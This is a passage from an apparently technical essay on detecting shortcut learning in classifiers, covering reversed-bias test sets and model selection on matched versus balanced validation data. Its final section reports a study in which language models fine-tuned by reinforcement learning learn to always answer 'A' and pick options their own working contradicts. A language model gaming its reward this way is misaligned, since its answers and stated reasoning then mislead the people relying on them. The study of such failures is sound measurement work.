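The ordinary AUROC did fall, which was some sign of a problem, but a score of 0.703 doesn't show that the view is responsible. Comparing AUROC between the two views didn't help either, because the cue is the same for every patient within a view and so can't directly change how the model ranks them.

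The change rate depends on the decision threshold, which was 0.5 here. At the lowest level of bias, duplicating the rarer combinations of view and effusion in the training data raised the rate from 7.0% to 21.4% without strengthening the planted link. This probably happened because the duplicates moved more predictions close to the threshold, where a small shift is enough to change the answer.

A separate classifier rated 99.6% of the generator's view changes as successful. But on those images, an effusion classifier matched the original diagnosis only 73% of the time, compared with 81% after edits to the patient's apparent sex and 83% after edits to age, so changing the view may have disturbed some of the evidence for effusion. Such checks are only as good as the classifiers used. When Xing and colleagues used six classifiers to score attempts to add or remove effusion, the success rate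 on identical images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, though all six ranked the competing generators in much the same order.

### Collecting a biased model's mistakes

Both resampling and editing require the tester to know the cue. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, avoided this by having a model sort the examples. They worked with text and tried three ways of finding what they called "anti-biased" examples:

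- **Hard examples.** Train a model and record how much probability it gives to the correct answer after each pass over the data. Examples with a low average count as anti-biased.
- **Partial input.** Train a model on only part of each example, such as the second of two sentences when the task is to say how the two relate. Whatever such a model gets right it probably gets from a cue, so the examples it finds hardest count as anti-biased.
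- **Minority examples.** Group examples that look similar to a trained model. An example whose answer differs from the most common answer in its group counts as anti-biased.

Reif and Schwartz removed the anti-biased examples from the training data and kept only anti-biased ones for testing. A small language model did the sorting, and larger ones took the test. On a task with two possible answers, deciding whether two questions posted online are duplicates, the accuracies of one of the larger models, RoBERTa-large, were:

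| Training data | Ordinary test | Hard examples | Partial input | Minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.0% | 59.4% | 78.6% | 73.5% |
| Random subset | 91.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| Biased subset of the same size | 88.3% | 49.0% | 60.3% | 31.3% |

After biased training, the model lost only about three points on the ordinary test but got more than two thirds of the minority examples wrong. The random subset shows that having less training data did not cause this.

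Because this method selects examples by failure, low scores on them are partly guaranteed. On WANLI, a harder dataset with three possible answers, a model trained on all the data got only 19.7% of the "hard" examples right, where guessing would give about 33%. Some of those errors may come from a shortcut, but others may occur because the examples are ambiguous, unusually difficult or mislabelled. The method also doesn't identify the shortcut, so a tester who finds a large drop in accuracy still has to read the examples to work out which cue the model was relying on.

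### What the scores mean

Here are four imaginary models on a task with two equally common answers. In the matched set, 95% of examples are aligned with the bias, and in the reversed-bias set, 95% conflict with it.

| Model | Matched | Balanced | Reversed-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the intended feature, with 90% accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Guesses | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Follows the cue and nothing else | 95.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
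| Uses both (98% right on aligned examples, 50% on conflicting ones) | 95.6% | 74.0% | 52.4% |

A model that has lost the skill and learned no shortcut scores near chance on the reversed set. To score well below chance, for instance by being wrong 95% of the time, a model must detect something that reliably goes with the answer and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the speech experiment, a detector with an error rate of 99.99% had separated the two classes almost perfectly but swapped their labels.

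A score near chance on the reversed set is harder to interpret. The guesser and the model that uses both features differ by only 2.4 points there, although the model that uses both features has kept much of the skill. The balanced set separates these two clearly, but it doesn't distinguish the guesser from the model that only follows the cue, so a tester needs both sets.

The balanced set also helps check how the biased sets were built. When the two biased sets mirror each other, as they do here, the balanced score should be exactly halfway between the other two, according to the accuracy formula from the previous section. This holds almost automatically for resampled sets, but it might not for edited images or for conflicting examples from another hospital. If the last model in the table scored 40% on an edited reversed set instead of 52.4%, the midpoint would be 67.8%, about six points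 below its score on unedited balanced data. Something other than the cue would have made the edited images harder. A balanced set would also reveal a model that had learnt to predict the opposite of what the cue suggests, because that model would score very well on the reversed set but no better than chance on the balanced one.

Chance accuracy is 50% only if both answers are equally common. In the least biased of Xing and colleagues' training sets, about 13% of images show effusion, and on such data a model that always answers "no effusion" is right about 87% of the time. Testers can make both answers equally common in each set, or use AUROC, whose chance level does not depend on class frequencies. Because of sampling error, it takes roughly 100 conflicting examples to clearly distinguish an accuracy of 40% on them from 50%.

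### Choosing a baseline

If a model can already do the task before fine-tuning, its score at that point is the natural baseline for a reversed-bias test. Suppose the model scores 60% on the test after fine-tuning. If it scored 85% before, its score has fallen by 25 points. If it also scored 60% before, fine-tuning did no measurable harm and the test may just be hard.

The model as it was before training on the biased data often can't serve as a baseline. The network in the first chest X-ray experiment, for example, had no way of recognising an enlarged heart before it was trained on X-rays. The alternative is a control model with the same starting point, amount of data and settings, but trained on data where the cue carries no information. The control is also useful when the earlier model can serve as a baseline. Fine-tuning on any narrow dataset can erode a skill, and the control shows how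 much of the loss since the earlier model would have happened without the bias.

Controls sometimes contain some of the bias themselves. The bottom row of Weng and colleagues' table is a proper control, since half of the enlarged hearts came with a pacemaker. Xing and colleagues describe their lowest level as having no bias, but effusion was still almost twice as common in PA images there. Reif and Schwartz's random subset has whatever bias the full dataset has. A control that shares some of the bias will also do worse on the reversed set, so comparing against it understates the damage from the bias.

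### What else changes when the bias is reversed

Adding noise to a recording reverses a cue, but it also makes the speech harder to analyse. Sahidullah and colleagues separated the two effects by editing both classes in the same way. The planted cue then doesn't indicate the class, so any rise in the error must come from something else, most obviously the poorer audio.

| Edited files | GMM, MP3 | GMM, noise | AASIST, MP3 | AASIST, noise |
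|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files, in training and testing | 12.2% | 23.6% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| All test files, no training files | 44.8% | 52.6% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Genuine in training, spoofed in testing | 99.99% | 99.98% | 36.0% | 99.8% |

Unfamiliar audio alone brought the GMM's error close to 50%, so a tester could not have attributed an error of 45% on a flipped set to the cue. The error rose far above 50% only when the cue was flipped.

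An edit applied to every file may still affect the classes differently. When the team zeroed the non-speech in all test files, the GMM, which had trained on unedited audio, had an error of 65.1%, worse than guessing. The error was 87.2% when they zeroed only the genuine test files and 1.8% when they zeroed only the spoofed ones. The GMM had evidently learnt from the original recordings to treat blank stretches as a sign of a fake. Earlier studies had reported that genuine and spoofed files in this benchmark differ in their silences.

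An edit can also remove the feature the model is meant to use. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested five versions of a newer speech detector with a range of edits. Removing all sound below 2 kHz from both classes made every version much worse, including those whose training had discouraged shortcuts. The team concluded that the edit had removed real traces of speech synthesis. Adding four seconds of silence to the start of a recording is a cleaner test because it leaves the speech intact. This raised one version's error score, a weighted sum of the two kinds of mistake, to almost 65 times its original value. Padding only the fakes had nearly the same effect as padding every recording, which suggests that padded fakes were passing as genuine.

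The factor of 65 is large partly because that version's cost started at only 0.004, and it rose to about 0.26. A version trained on recordings with some of the silence trimmed off went from 0.203 to about 0.30 when the team padded the fakes. It was less sensitive to silence, but it was the worse detector both before and after the edit. Testers should report the scores alongside any ratio or change.

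Paired edits deal with most of these problems. If each test example appears once in its original form and once with the cue changed, the difficulty of the cases, the correct answers and the class frequencies are the same in both sets. Only the cue and any side effects of the edit differ. Xing and colleagues' mirrored and recoloured images partly control for side effects, but an ordinary program made them, so they lack any flaws that the generator introduces. A better control would run an image through the generator without changing the view. Comparing bias levels partly makes up for the lack of this control. The same generator made the edits for all ten levels, so its flaws alone would not explain why the change rate rose with the bias.

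### When the cue can't simply be flipped

Some cues are partly legitimate. Older patients really do have more of many diseases, so a model that takes age into account may be using sound medical knowledge, and a test set with the relation reversed would penalise it for that. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, changed the model instead of the test data:

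1. Give a diagnostic network a second output that predicts the patient's age.
2. During training, vary how that output affects the rest of the network. A positive setting makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes information about age out.
3. Freeze each finished network and train a simple predictor to recover age from its internal features. The smaller the error, the more the network encodes age.
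4. See whether the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair, meaning that their error rates vary more with age.

With 25 settings and five repetitions of each, this took 125 networks per dataset. For effusion, the team ran the test on the original X-rays and on two resampled versions:

| Dataset | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUROC for effusion | Rank correlation of age-prediction error with unfairness |
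|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | Removed | 0.883 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

A negative correlation means that networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair, which Brown and colleagues take as the sign of a shortcut. The biased data also produced the highest AUROC, because age predicted the answer better there.

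Measuring how strongly a network encodes age was not enough to show whether it relied on age, because a network can encode a cue without using it for the diagnosis. Among networks from which age could be predicted to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age after training on balanced data and by 47% per decade after training on biased data.

The method requires age labels and many rounds of training, and it works only if the settings change how strongly the networks encode age. Brown and colleagues add that the method tests whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much damage the shortcut does.

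They also applied the method to a model for skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. These findings are consistent with a shortcut, but varying the age encoding had no statistically significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). The team concluded that the disparity probably had another cause, such as acne looking different at different ages or poorer labels for some groups. That is possible, but the correlation is not much weaker than the −0.22 they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the acne result is only weak evidence against a shortcut.

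## What goes wrong when models are chosen on matched validation data

Developers use validation data to choose a model as well as to measure it. Training produces many candidates: a copy saved after each pass over the data (a *checkpoint*), versions with different settings, and often versions trained by competing methods. Developers usually keep whichever scores highest on the validation set. Zhang and colleagues chose their chest X-ray model this way from the checkpoints of 20 passes over the data. All 48 of their validation images were aligned, so the selection could not favour a checkpoint that relied on the heart over one that relied on the view.

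Selecting models on matched validation data often favours the shortcut. Of the two hypothetical models compared earlier, the one that relied on the cue scored 95.6% on matched data, while the sounder one scored 90.0%. A team that tries fifty settings and keeps the model with the highest matched score is in effect searching for models that rely on the cue, and each extra setting gives it another chance to find one.

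### Why the better model loses

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that lowers its training error by exploiting a correlation will also have a low error on validation data with the same correlation.

The other reason is that networks tend to learn the cue early and the conflicting examples late. To stop relying on the cue, a network has to unlearn part of what it has learnt, and in the meantime it can lose accuracy on aligned examples. Suppose that over a few passes through the training data, its accuracy rises from 30% to 60% on conflicting examples and falls from 99% to 97% on aligned ones. Its overall accuracy would rise by 14 points on a balanced set but fall by 0.4 points on a matched set with 95% aligned examples. Many developers use *early stopping*, which ends training once the validation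 score stops improving, so with the matched set they would keep the older, worse version.

The team saw such a stretch while training a ResNet-34 on Waterbirds. Accuracy on conflicting validation images kept rising while accuracy on aligned images fell, pulling down the overall average, and both recovered later. This was one network on one dataset. Since the average recovered, a developer who trained to the end would have avoided this problem, though not the general preference for the shortcut.

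### Repairs that disappear during tuning

The harm is easiest to see in methods meant to remove shortcuts. Most have a setting that controls how strong the correction is, and at one end of its range there is no correction. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed one such method. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model with the training examples the first got wrong counted several times. With a multiplier of 1, this is ordinary training, so a developer who chooses the multiplier by accuracy on matched validation data may well pick a value that corrects very little.

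Liu and colleagues measured how much the tuning target matters for their own method and two older ones. CVaR DRO trains on the fraction of examples with the highest loss (the error measure that training reduces). Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples the biased model finds hard. None of the three uses cue labels in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, depending on whether the team chose the settings by average or by worst-group accuracy on the validation set:

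| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Celebrity photos, tuned for average | Celebrity photos, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Ordinary training, tuned for the worst group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on the celebrity photographs. All three repairs scored lower than this when tuned for average accuracy, so the selection criterion mattered more than the training method. Tuning for the average typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights, both of which make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions in its training data.

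One complication in the Waterbirds columns is that the background does not predict the bird in that validation set, so a plain average already counts conflicting images far more heavily than a matched set would. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore weighted the validation images so that each group counted as much as it does in the training data. They then tuned several methods by average accuracy and computed what they call the *price of unawareness*, which is the best worst-group accuracy among all the settings tried, divided by the worst-group accuracy of the setting chosen by validation score. A price of 1 means that choosing without cue labels did not lower worst-group accuracy.

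| Method, on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy of the chosen model | Price of unawareness | Best available worst-group accuracy (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.7% | 44.9% | 1.03 | 46% |
| Learning from Failure | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.32 | 68% |
| Just Train Twice | 97.7% | 44.5% | 1.36 | 60% |
| MaskTune | 98.2% | 35.7% | 1.53 | 54% |

The last column is the loss from choosing on matched validation data, multiplied by the chosen model's score. MaskTune, which masks the parts of each image that a first model relied on and then trains further, has the highest average accuracy here and the lowest worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice could have reached about 60% but did no better than ordinary training. For ordinary training, choosing by validation score worked well. The chosen setting reached 44.9% on the worst group, against an average of 27.2%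 across the settings tried, but even the best setting reached only about 46%. The loss also varied between tasks, and MaskTune had none on one task with coloured digits.

The team's own method, TAB, has no settings of its own, which leaves the developer almost nothing to choose. It records each training example's loss throughout a first training run and uses these loss histories to split each class into two clusters. It then duplicates examples from the smaller cluster, which tends to contain more of the conflicting ones, and trains again. TAB reached 55.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. But the experiments used validation accuracy to stop the final training run and took the learning rate from the tuned ordinary model, so the matched validation set still had some influence.

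### Three selection rules on Colored MNIST

An earlier study had already argued that a method for coping with new environments is incomplete until it says how to choose its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced the DomainBed protocol and trained 45,900 networks with it. They concluded that ordinary training, carefully done, matched or beat the specialised methods of the time. DomainBed offers three ways to choose among 20 random settings:

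- **Training-environment validation.** Hold back part of each training environment, pool these parts, and keep the model that is most accurate on the pool.
- **Leave one environment out.** Train with one training environment missing, test on the missing one, repeat for each, and keep the settings with the best average.
- **Test-environment validation.** Keep the model that is most accurate on held-out data from the test environment. The paper calls this an "oracle".

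On Colored MNIST, we can work out which rule each of these would favour from how often colour and shape correctly predict the label. Colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment, while the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in all three.

| Selection rule | Score of a colour-only model | Score of a shape-only model | Model kept |
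|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Leave one environment out | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Test-environment validation | 10% | 75% | Shape |

These figures come from how the task is built, not from training runs. They fit the DomainBed results mentioned earlier, in which no method got above 10.5% in the reversed environment.

Leaving out one training environment for validation doesn't expose the colour shortcut here, because both environments have the bias in the same direction and a colour rule learnt in one works in the other. If colour were right 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, a colour rule learnt in either would score 10% in the other, and the shape model would easily outscore it. But a developer with such a pair of environments already has reversed-bias data.

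Liu and colleagues needed cue labels on the validation set, and suggested future work on doing without them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz needed data from the test environment to get a selection rule that would pick the shape model. Researchers have since worked on removing these requirements.

### Balancing by a biased model's predictions

If nobody has labelled the cue, the answers of a biased model can stand in for the labels. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, do this in three steps:

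1. Train a network on the training images without their labels, by *self-supervised learning*, in which the network learns by, for example, matching altered copies of the same image.
2. Freeze it and train a single linear layer on top to predict the answers. Such a simple classifier tends to pick up the cue and miss the exceptions.
3. Sort the validation examples into cells by their correct answer *y* and the biased model's answer *b*, and average a candidate's accuracy over the cells.

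With *K* possible answers, and *S*(*y*, *b*) for the validation examples in one cell, the score of a candidate *f* is

balanced score(*f*) = (1/*K*²) · Σ over all *y* and *b* of [accuracy of *f* on *S*(*y*, *b*)].

The chest X-rays would fall into four cells. If the biased model always followed the view, the cell for enlarged hearts that it calls normal would contain exactly the enlarged hearts in PA images. The cells would then be the true groups, and the imaginary models from before would score 90.0% and 64.5%, which ranks them correctly. If the biased model made no errors, the cells where its answer differs from the label would be empty, and the developer would be back to using ordinary matched accuracy.

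It therefore matters a great deal how biased the reference model is. The team tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruptions, where 1% of training examples were conflicting. Across many random settings, the balanced score correlated with balanced test accuracy at 0.82 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.89) when the reference model came from the steps above, and at 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) when it was an ordinary network trained from start to finish. The intervals overlap, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The team suggests that the ordinary network does worse because it may fit its training set completely and stop making the informative errors.

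For Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, they used the lowest cell accuracy, which they found more suitable than the average when there are few classes. Their models reached 86.1% and 86.5% accuracy on the true worst groups. These results don't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the team also used the biased model's answers to change the training.

### Splitting the validation set into inferred environments

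Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, came closer to isolating the effect of model selection. They start from a trained, biased network and split the held-out data in half. They use one half to retrain the last layer on an equal number of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class, and the other to choose the settings, chiefly how many examples to take.

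To make that choice without cue labels, they use an older algorithm called EIIL. It takes the biased network's predictions and looks for the split of the data into two environments where the relation between those predictions and the right answer differs most. Dividing each environment by answer gives four sets in a two-class task, and the team keeps the version with the best accuracy on its worst set. The sets only need to contain clearly different shares of conflicting examples and don't have to match the true groups. On the datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share differed by an average of 28.7 points between the two environments of a class.

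The team also ran the same retraining with the true groups for selection, so the two middle rows of this table differ only in how they chose the model:

| Method | Cue labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Celebrity photos, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing by a biased model | None | 86.1% (±1.5) | 86.5% (±3.7) |
| Last-layer retraining, inferred environments | None | 88.4% (±3.1) | 85.3% (±0.4) |
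| Last-layer retraining, true groups | For selection | 89.4% (±0.3) | 84.6% (±1.6) |
| Group DRO | For training and selection | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains directly on the worst group's error. Without labels, Ghaznavi and colleagues' method scored about one point lower on Waterbirds and no lower on the celebrity photographs, differences no larger than the variation between runs. On UrbanCars, a set of composite car images with two cues, it scored 82.1% without labels and 83.5% with them, while the unrepaired network scored 18.7%.

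Waterbirds is an easy test for either remedy because its standard validation set has many conflicting images. The celebrity photographs are harder because blond men are rare among them. I expect most real projects to be more like the celebrity photographs, so the results there are more encouraging.

Inferred environments do not work for every kind of imbalance. On a collection of online comments and on the sentence-pair task with "never" as a cue, the minority group's share of each class examined differed by only about one or two percentage points between environments, so performance in the worst environment was a poor indicator of performance on the worst group. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat both datasets as out of scope.

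Choosing models by labelled groups can also go wrong when the labels cover only one of several cues, because a validation set balanced for that cue can still share the training bias in an unknown one. The team built images with a CIFAR-10 photograph on top and, below it, a digit or an item of clothing in red or green. The kind of object below and its colour were both cues, but only the first was labelled. When colour was strongly correlated with the answer, choosing by the labelled groups gave worse results than choosing by inferred environments.

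Both remedies depend on the data containing conflicting examples. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested a case without them, using photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The task was to name the shape, and each shape appeared in only some of the colours. With two colours per shape, ordinary training scored 31.9% on a balanced test, and group DRO scored 31.2% even though it had all the cue labels. Their own method reached 59.6%, which they credit to self-supervised pre-training rather than the selection rule.

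### When a handful of images decides

Even true group labels are of limited use when a group is tiny. Delzer and Bender tried several methods to repair their biased networks and chose most of the repaired versions by *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. In one version of the hair-colour task, the 200 validation photographs included only two blond men. Each counted for 12.5 percentage points of the score, while every other photograph counted for at most half a point.

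If the validation data include only two blond men, a model that recognises blond hair on 30% of men will get both right 9% of the time. Among 20 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets both right is 85%. A much better model, right on 80% of blond men, would get at least one of the two wrong 36% of the time. Versions of one network tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance that at least one weak model gets both right is lower than 85%, but trying more versions still raises it.

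One of the repair methods removes the cue from the network's internal features at a layer the developer has to choose. On the hair-colour task, the validation score was highest at layer 1 but the test score was highest at layer 6, so Delzer and Bender seem to have ended up with an inferior model. On the simple Squares images, both scores were highest at the same layer. On photographs of ovarian follicles, where the rare groups were larger, the chosen model scored 76.6% on the test, while an otherwise identical model that located the cue differently would have scored 81.1%.

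Errors in the group labels made the problem worse. When the labels came from an automatic tool, using validation scores on the follicle images to choose between versions of another repair method worked about as well as choosing at random. Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO gave steadier results partly because it had few settings to tune, and so fewer chances to pass validation by luck.

Liu and colleagues had earlier found that small validation sets can be enough. Just Train Twice kept its worst-group accuracy (86.9%) with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On the celebrity photographs, a twentieth (993 images) still worked (82.2%). Those 993 images would include eight or nine blond men if they were as rare as in training, and a twentieth of the Waterbirds set would include about seven waterbirds on land. The number of conflicting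 examples alone evidently doesn't determine whether the choice of model will be reliable.

### Separate reversed sets for choosing and testing

Choosing a model on a reversed-bias test set would stop selection from favoring the shortcut, but the chosen model's score on that set would no longer be a fair estimate of its accuracy. Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 50% on conflicting examples. On a test with 100 such examples, their scores will vary around 50% with a standard error of 5 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, which is nine points too high by chance.

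Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed model selection on the test environment, but they limited each method to 20 tries, fixed the length of training, and ruled out early stopping. They still do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, and they warn against comparing its results with those of methods tuned without access to the test environment. Some researchers have nevertheless tuned their published methods on test data.

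The solution is to hold two reversed-bias sets:

1. Before training, divide the conflicting examples into a validation part and a test part. Keep all images of one patient, and all edited copies of one original, in the same part.
2. Build a reversed validation set and a reversed test set from them, and do the same for the matched data.
3. Choose the checkpoint, settings and method with the two validation sets.
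4. Run the finished model on the two test sets once, and report both scores.

The matched validation set is still useful in the third step. If the matched and reversed sets mirror each other, the average of their scores is the balanced accuracy. Using this average guards against a repair that overcorrects and makes the model predict the opposite of what the cue suggests.

Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, follow the same principle with balanced sets. On five of their six datasets, they train on biased data, choose models on an unbiased validation set and report results on a separate unbiased test set, which they describe as standard practice in the field. Under this protocol, balanced accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.0% for ordinary training, 86.7% and 87.4% for their two methods, and 89.4% for a rival method called CIRCE. They suggest that CIRCE's larger search over settings might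 explain its lead. A separate test set keeps lucky model selection from inflating the reported score, but a method that gets more tries can still end up with a better model.

Separating the validation and test cases makes the test smaller. If 1,000 held-out X-rays include 50 conflicting ones, an even split leaves 25 for the final measurement, and an accuracy near 50% then has a standard error of 10 percentage points instead of 7. Edited images can replace some of the real conflicting cases in the validation set, where a rough ranking of models is often enough, which leaves more real cases for the test.

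## How fine-tuning can install a shortcut in a capable model

The chest X-ray network was new to its task, so it had no skill to lose. Developers now often fine-tune models that can already do the task. For example, a language model can usually solve school mathematics problems before it is fine-tuned on them. Such a model does not need a cue to answer correctly. When the fine-tuning data contain a cue, some models keep using their skill, but many switch to the cue anyway.

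### What pretraining protects against

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two reasons why a fine-tuned model may fail on new data. The new data may contain something that the fine-tuning data lacked, such as photographs taken at night, or they may contain the same kinds of examples in different proportions. For example, if 90% of the cats in the training photographs were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, a model may fail when most of the cats are outdoors, even though it has seen a few outdoor cats. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with the first problem but not the second.

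They derive the rule from logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training by gradient descent ends at

final weights = (a part that depends only on the training data) + (the part of the initial weights that training never changes).

Training changes the weights only along directions in which the training inputs vary. If the training data include some cats outdoors, a new picture of a cat outdoors lies within those directions, so the part of the weights that training left unchanged has no effect on the answer. A pretrained model and one that started from random weights then treat the picture identically.

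The proof assumes that no choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. That rules out a cue that is never wrong, at least if the classifier can read the cue directly, and in that case the starting point can matter. Take a linear model that adds up two signals, one of size *s* from the intended feature and one of size *c* from the cue, and suppose both are right on every training example. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the size of its signal. After a total amount of updating *k*, the intended feature's contribution has grown by *k*·*s*² and the cue's by *k*·*c*². On a conflicting example the two pull in opposite directions, so

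score for the right answer = (initial lead of the intended feature) + *k*·(*s*² − *c*²).

A pretrained model initially relies more on the intended feature than on the shortcut cue. It continues to do so during fine-tuning if the intended feature gives at least as strong a signal as the cue. If the cue's signal is stronger, enough training will make the model rely more on the cue.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their rule on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by adding a colour tint to each picture. The tint depended on the class in half of the training images and was random in the other half. The test was balanced because all its images had random tints. The team trained a network from scratch and plotted its balanced accuracy against its matched accuracy at successive stages of training. The points formed a nearly straight line. They then fine-tuned two pretrained networks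 on the tinted images and measured how far above the line these scored. This distance, called *effective robustness*, was close to zero. When the test images instead had tints absent from training, or were turned upside down, the pretrained networks scored well above the line.

Pretraining did help somewhat when 90% of the training images had the class's tint, perhaps because pretrained networks learn more from the few images without it. Fine-tuning with small updates or few passes over the data also preserved some robustness to the planted tint. But it generally gave lower accuracy on both kinds of test data, so a developer who chose settings by matched validation accuracy would have rejected it.

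An earlier explanation of how fine-tuning damages a model concerns only unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning a whole network with *linear probing*, which freezes the network and trains only its last layer. Over ten pairs of datasets, full fine-tuning did better on data like the training data (85% against 83%) but worse on data from elsewhere (59% against 66%). The paper's explanation is that the last layer usually starts with random weights, and while it learns, the earlier layers also change, mainly in how they represent inputs like the training data. The finished last layer fits these altered features, so it works poorly on unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less.

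Training the last layer first and then the whole network largely prevented this, and accuracy on data from other sources was 10 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried the same method on the planted tint, but it did not make the model more robust. A last layer trained on biased data can learn to rely on the tint before the rest of the network changes.

### Training on questions whose answer is always A

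Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built two versions of a multiple-choice training set from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. They had a language model write three plausible wrong answers to each problem they used, which gave 1,266 four-option questions. In the biased version, the correct answer was always option A, so a model could answer correctly from position alone. For the control version, they shuffled the options of the same questions. Every label in the biased version is correct, so checking the labels one by one would not reveal the bias.

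The team trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, using three random seeds. The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on the chosen letter and on the format, but not on whether the working was correct. Training went through three stages:

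1. The model gives only a letter.
2. It gives a letter and then its reasoning.
3. It gives its reasoning and then a letter, as in the final test.

The test consisted of 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions. It was therefore a balanced test, on which a model that always chooses A would score about 25%. For two of the models, the results were:

| Model | Correct option in training | Test accuracy | Share of answers that were A |
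|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shuffled | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Always A | 31% | 94% |

The scores also allow an estimate of how the biased Llama model would do on a reversed-bias test, where A is never correct. If A was correct in a quarter of the test questions and the model got all of those right, it got about 8% of the others right (6 of every 75). It would then score about 8% on the reversed-bias test, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

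The preference for A appeared during training. Mishra and colleagues tracked how often models answered A on shuffled validation questions and marked the first checkpoint at which a model's average reached 75%. Susceptible models shifted quickly towards A during the biased curriculum, but the timing varied considerably between models and seeds. A matched validation set could not have revealed the change, because A is always the correct answer there.

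The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy and showed little preference for A. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.1 8B collapsed while the smaller Qwen2.5 7B held up fairly well. Part of the explanation may be that GRPO learns from differences in reward between a model's answers to the same question, so a model that already solves nearly every question gains little by switching to A. The control version of Llama 3.1 8B also solved most of the test questions, but it could write out its working first. In the first two training stages, the letter came before any working, which makes the questions hardest to solve and gives the most advantage to always choosing A. Training only in the third format would show how much those early stages contributed.

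### Three reasons why a score can fall

The biased Qwen model's 26% is roughly what guessing would give, so the score alone doesn't show what happened to its mathematics. Fine-tuning may have destroyed the skill. The skill may also be intact, with the cue overriding it when the model chooses an answer. Or the model may have relied on the cue before anyone fine-tuned it. These can occur together, but they leave different traces:

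| Measurement | Skill lost | Cue overrides the skill | Cue already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on conflicting examples before fine-tuning | High | High | Low |
| Wrong answers after fine-tuning | Spread over the options | Mostly where the cue points | Mostly where the cue points |
| Written working, or answers when the cue is absent | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Could be either |

The second row suggests that the biased models that collapsed were relying on the cue. A model that had only lost mathematical ability would be unlikely to choose A 99% of the time. The preference emerged during biased training, and the control models in the table chose A in 26% and 33% of cases, not far from the expected 25%.

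Mishra and colleagues examined the third row by looking for *reasoning-answer decoupling*, where the working reaches the correct result but the model chooses a wrong option. In one example, the biased Qwen2.5 3B model correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The team counted such cases in two ways. A numeric check compared the last number in the working with the correct answer, and a second language model judged whether the working supported the correct solution. The rates below are shares of all test answers:

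| Model | Numeric check, control | Numeric check, biased | Judge, control | Judge, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
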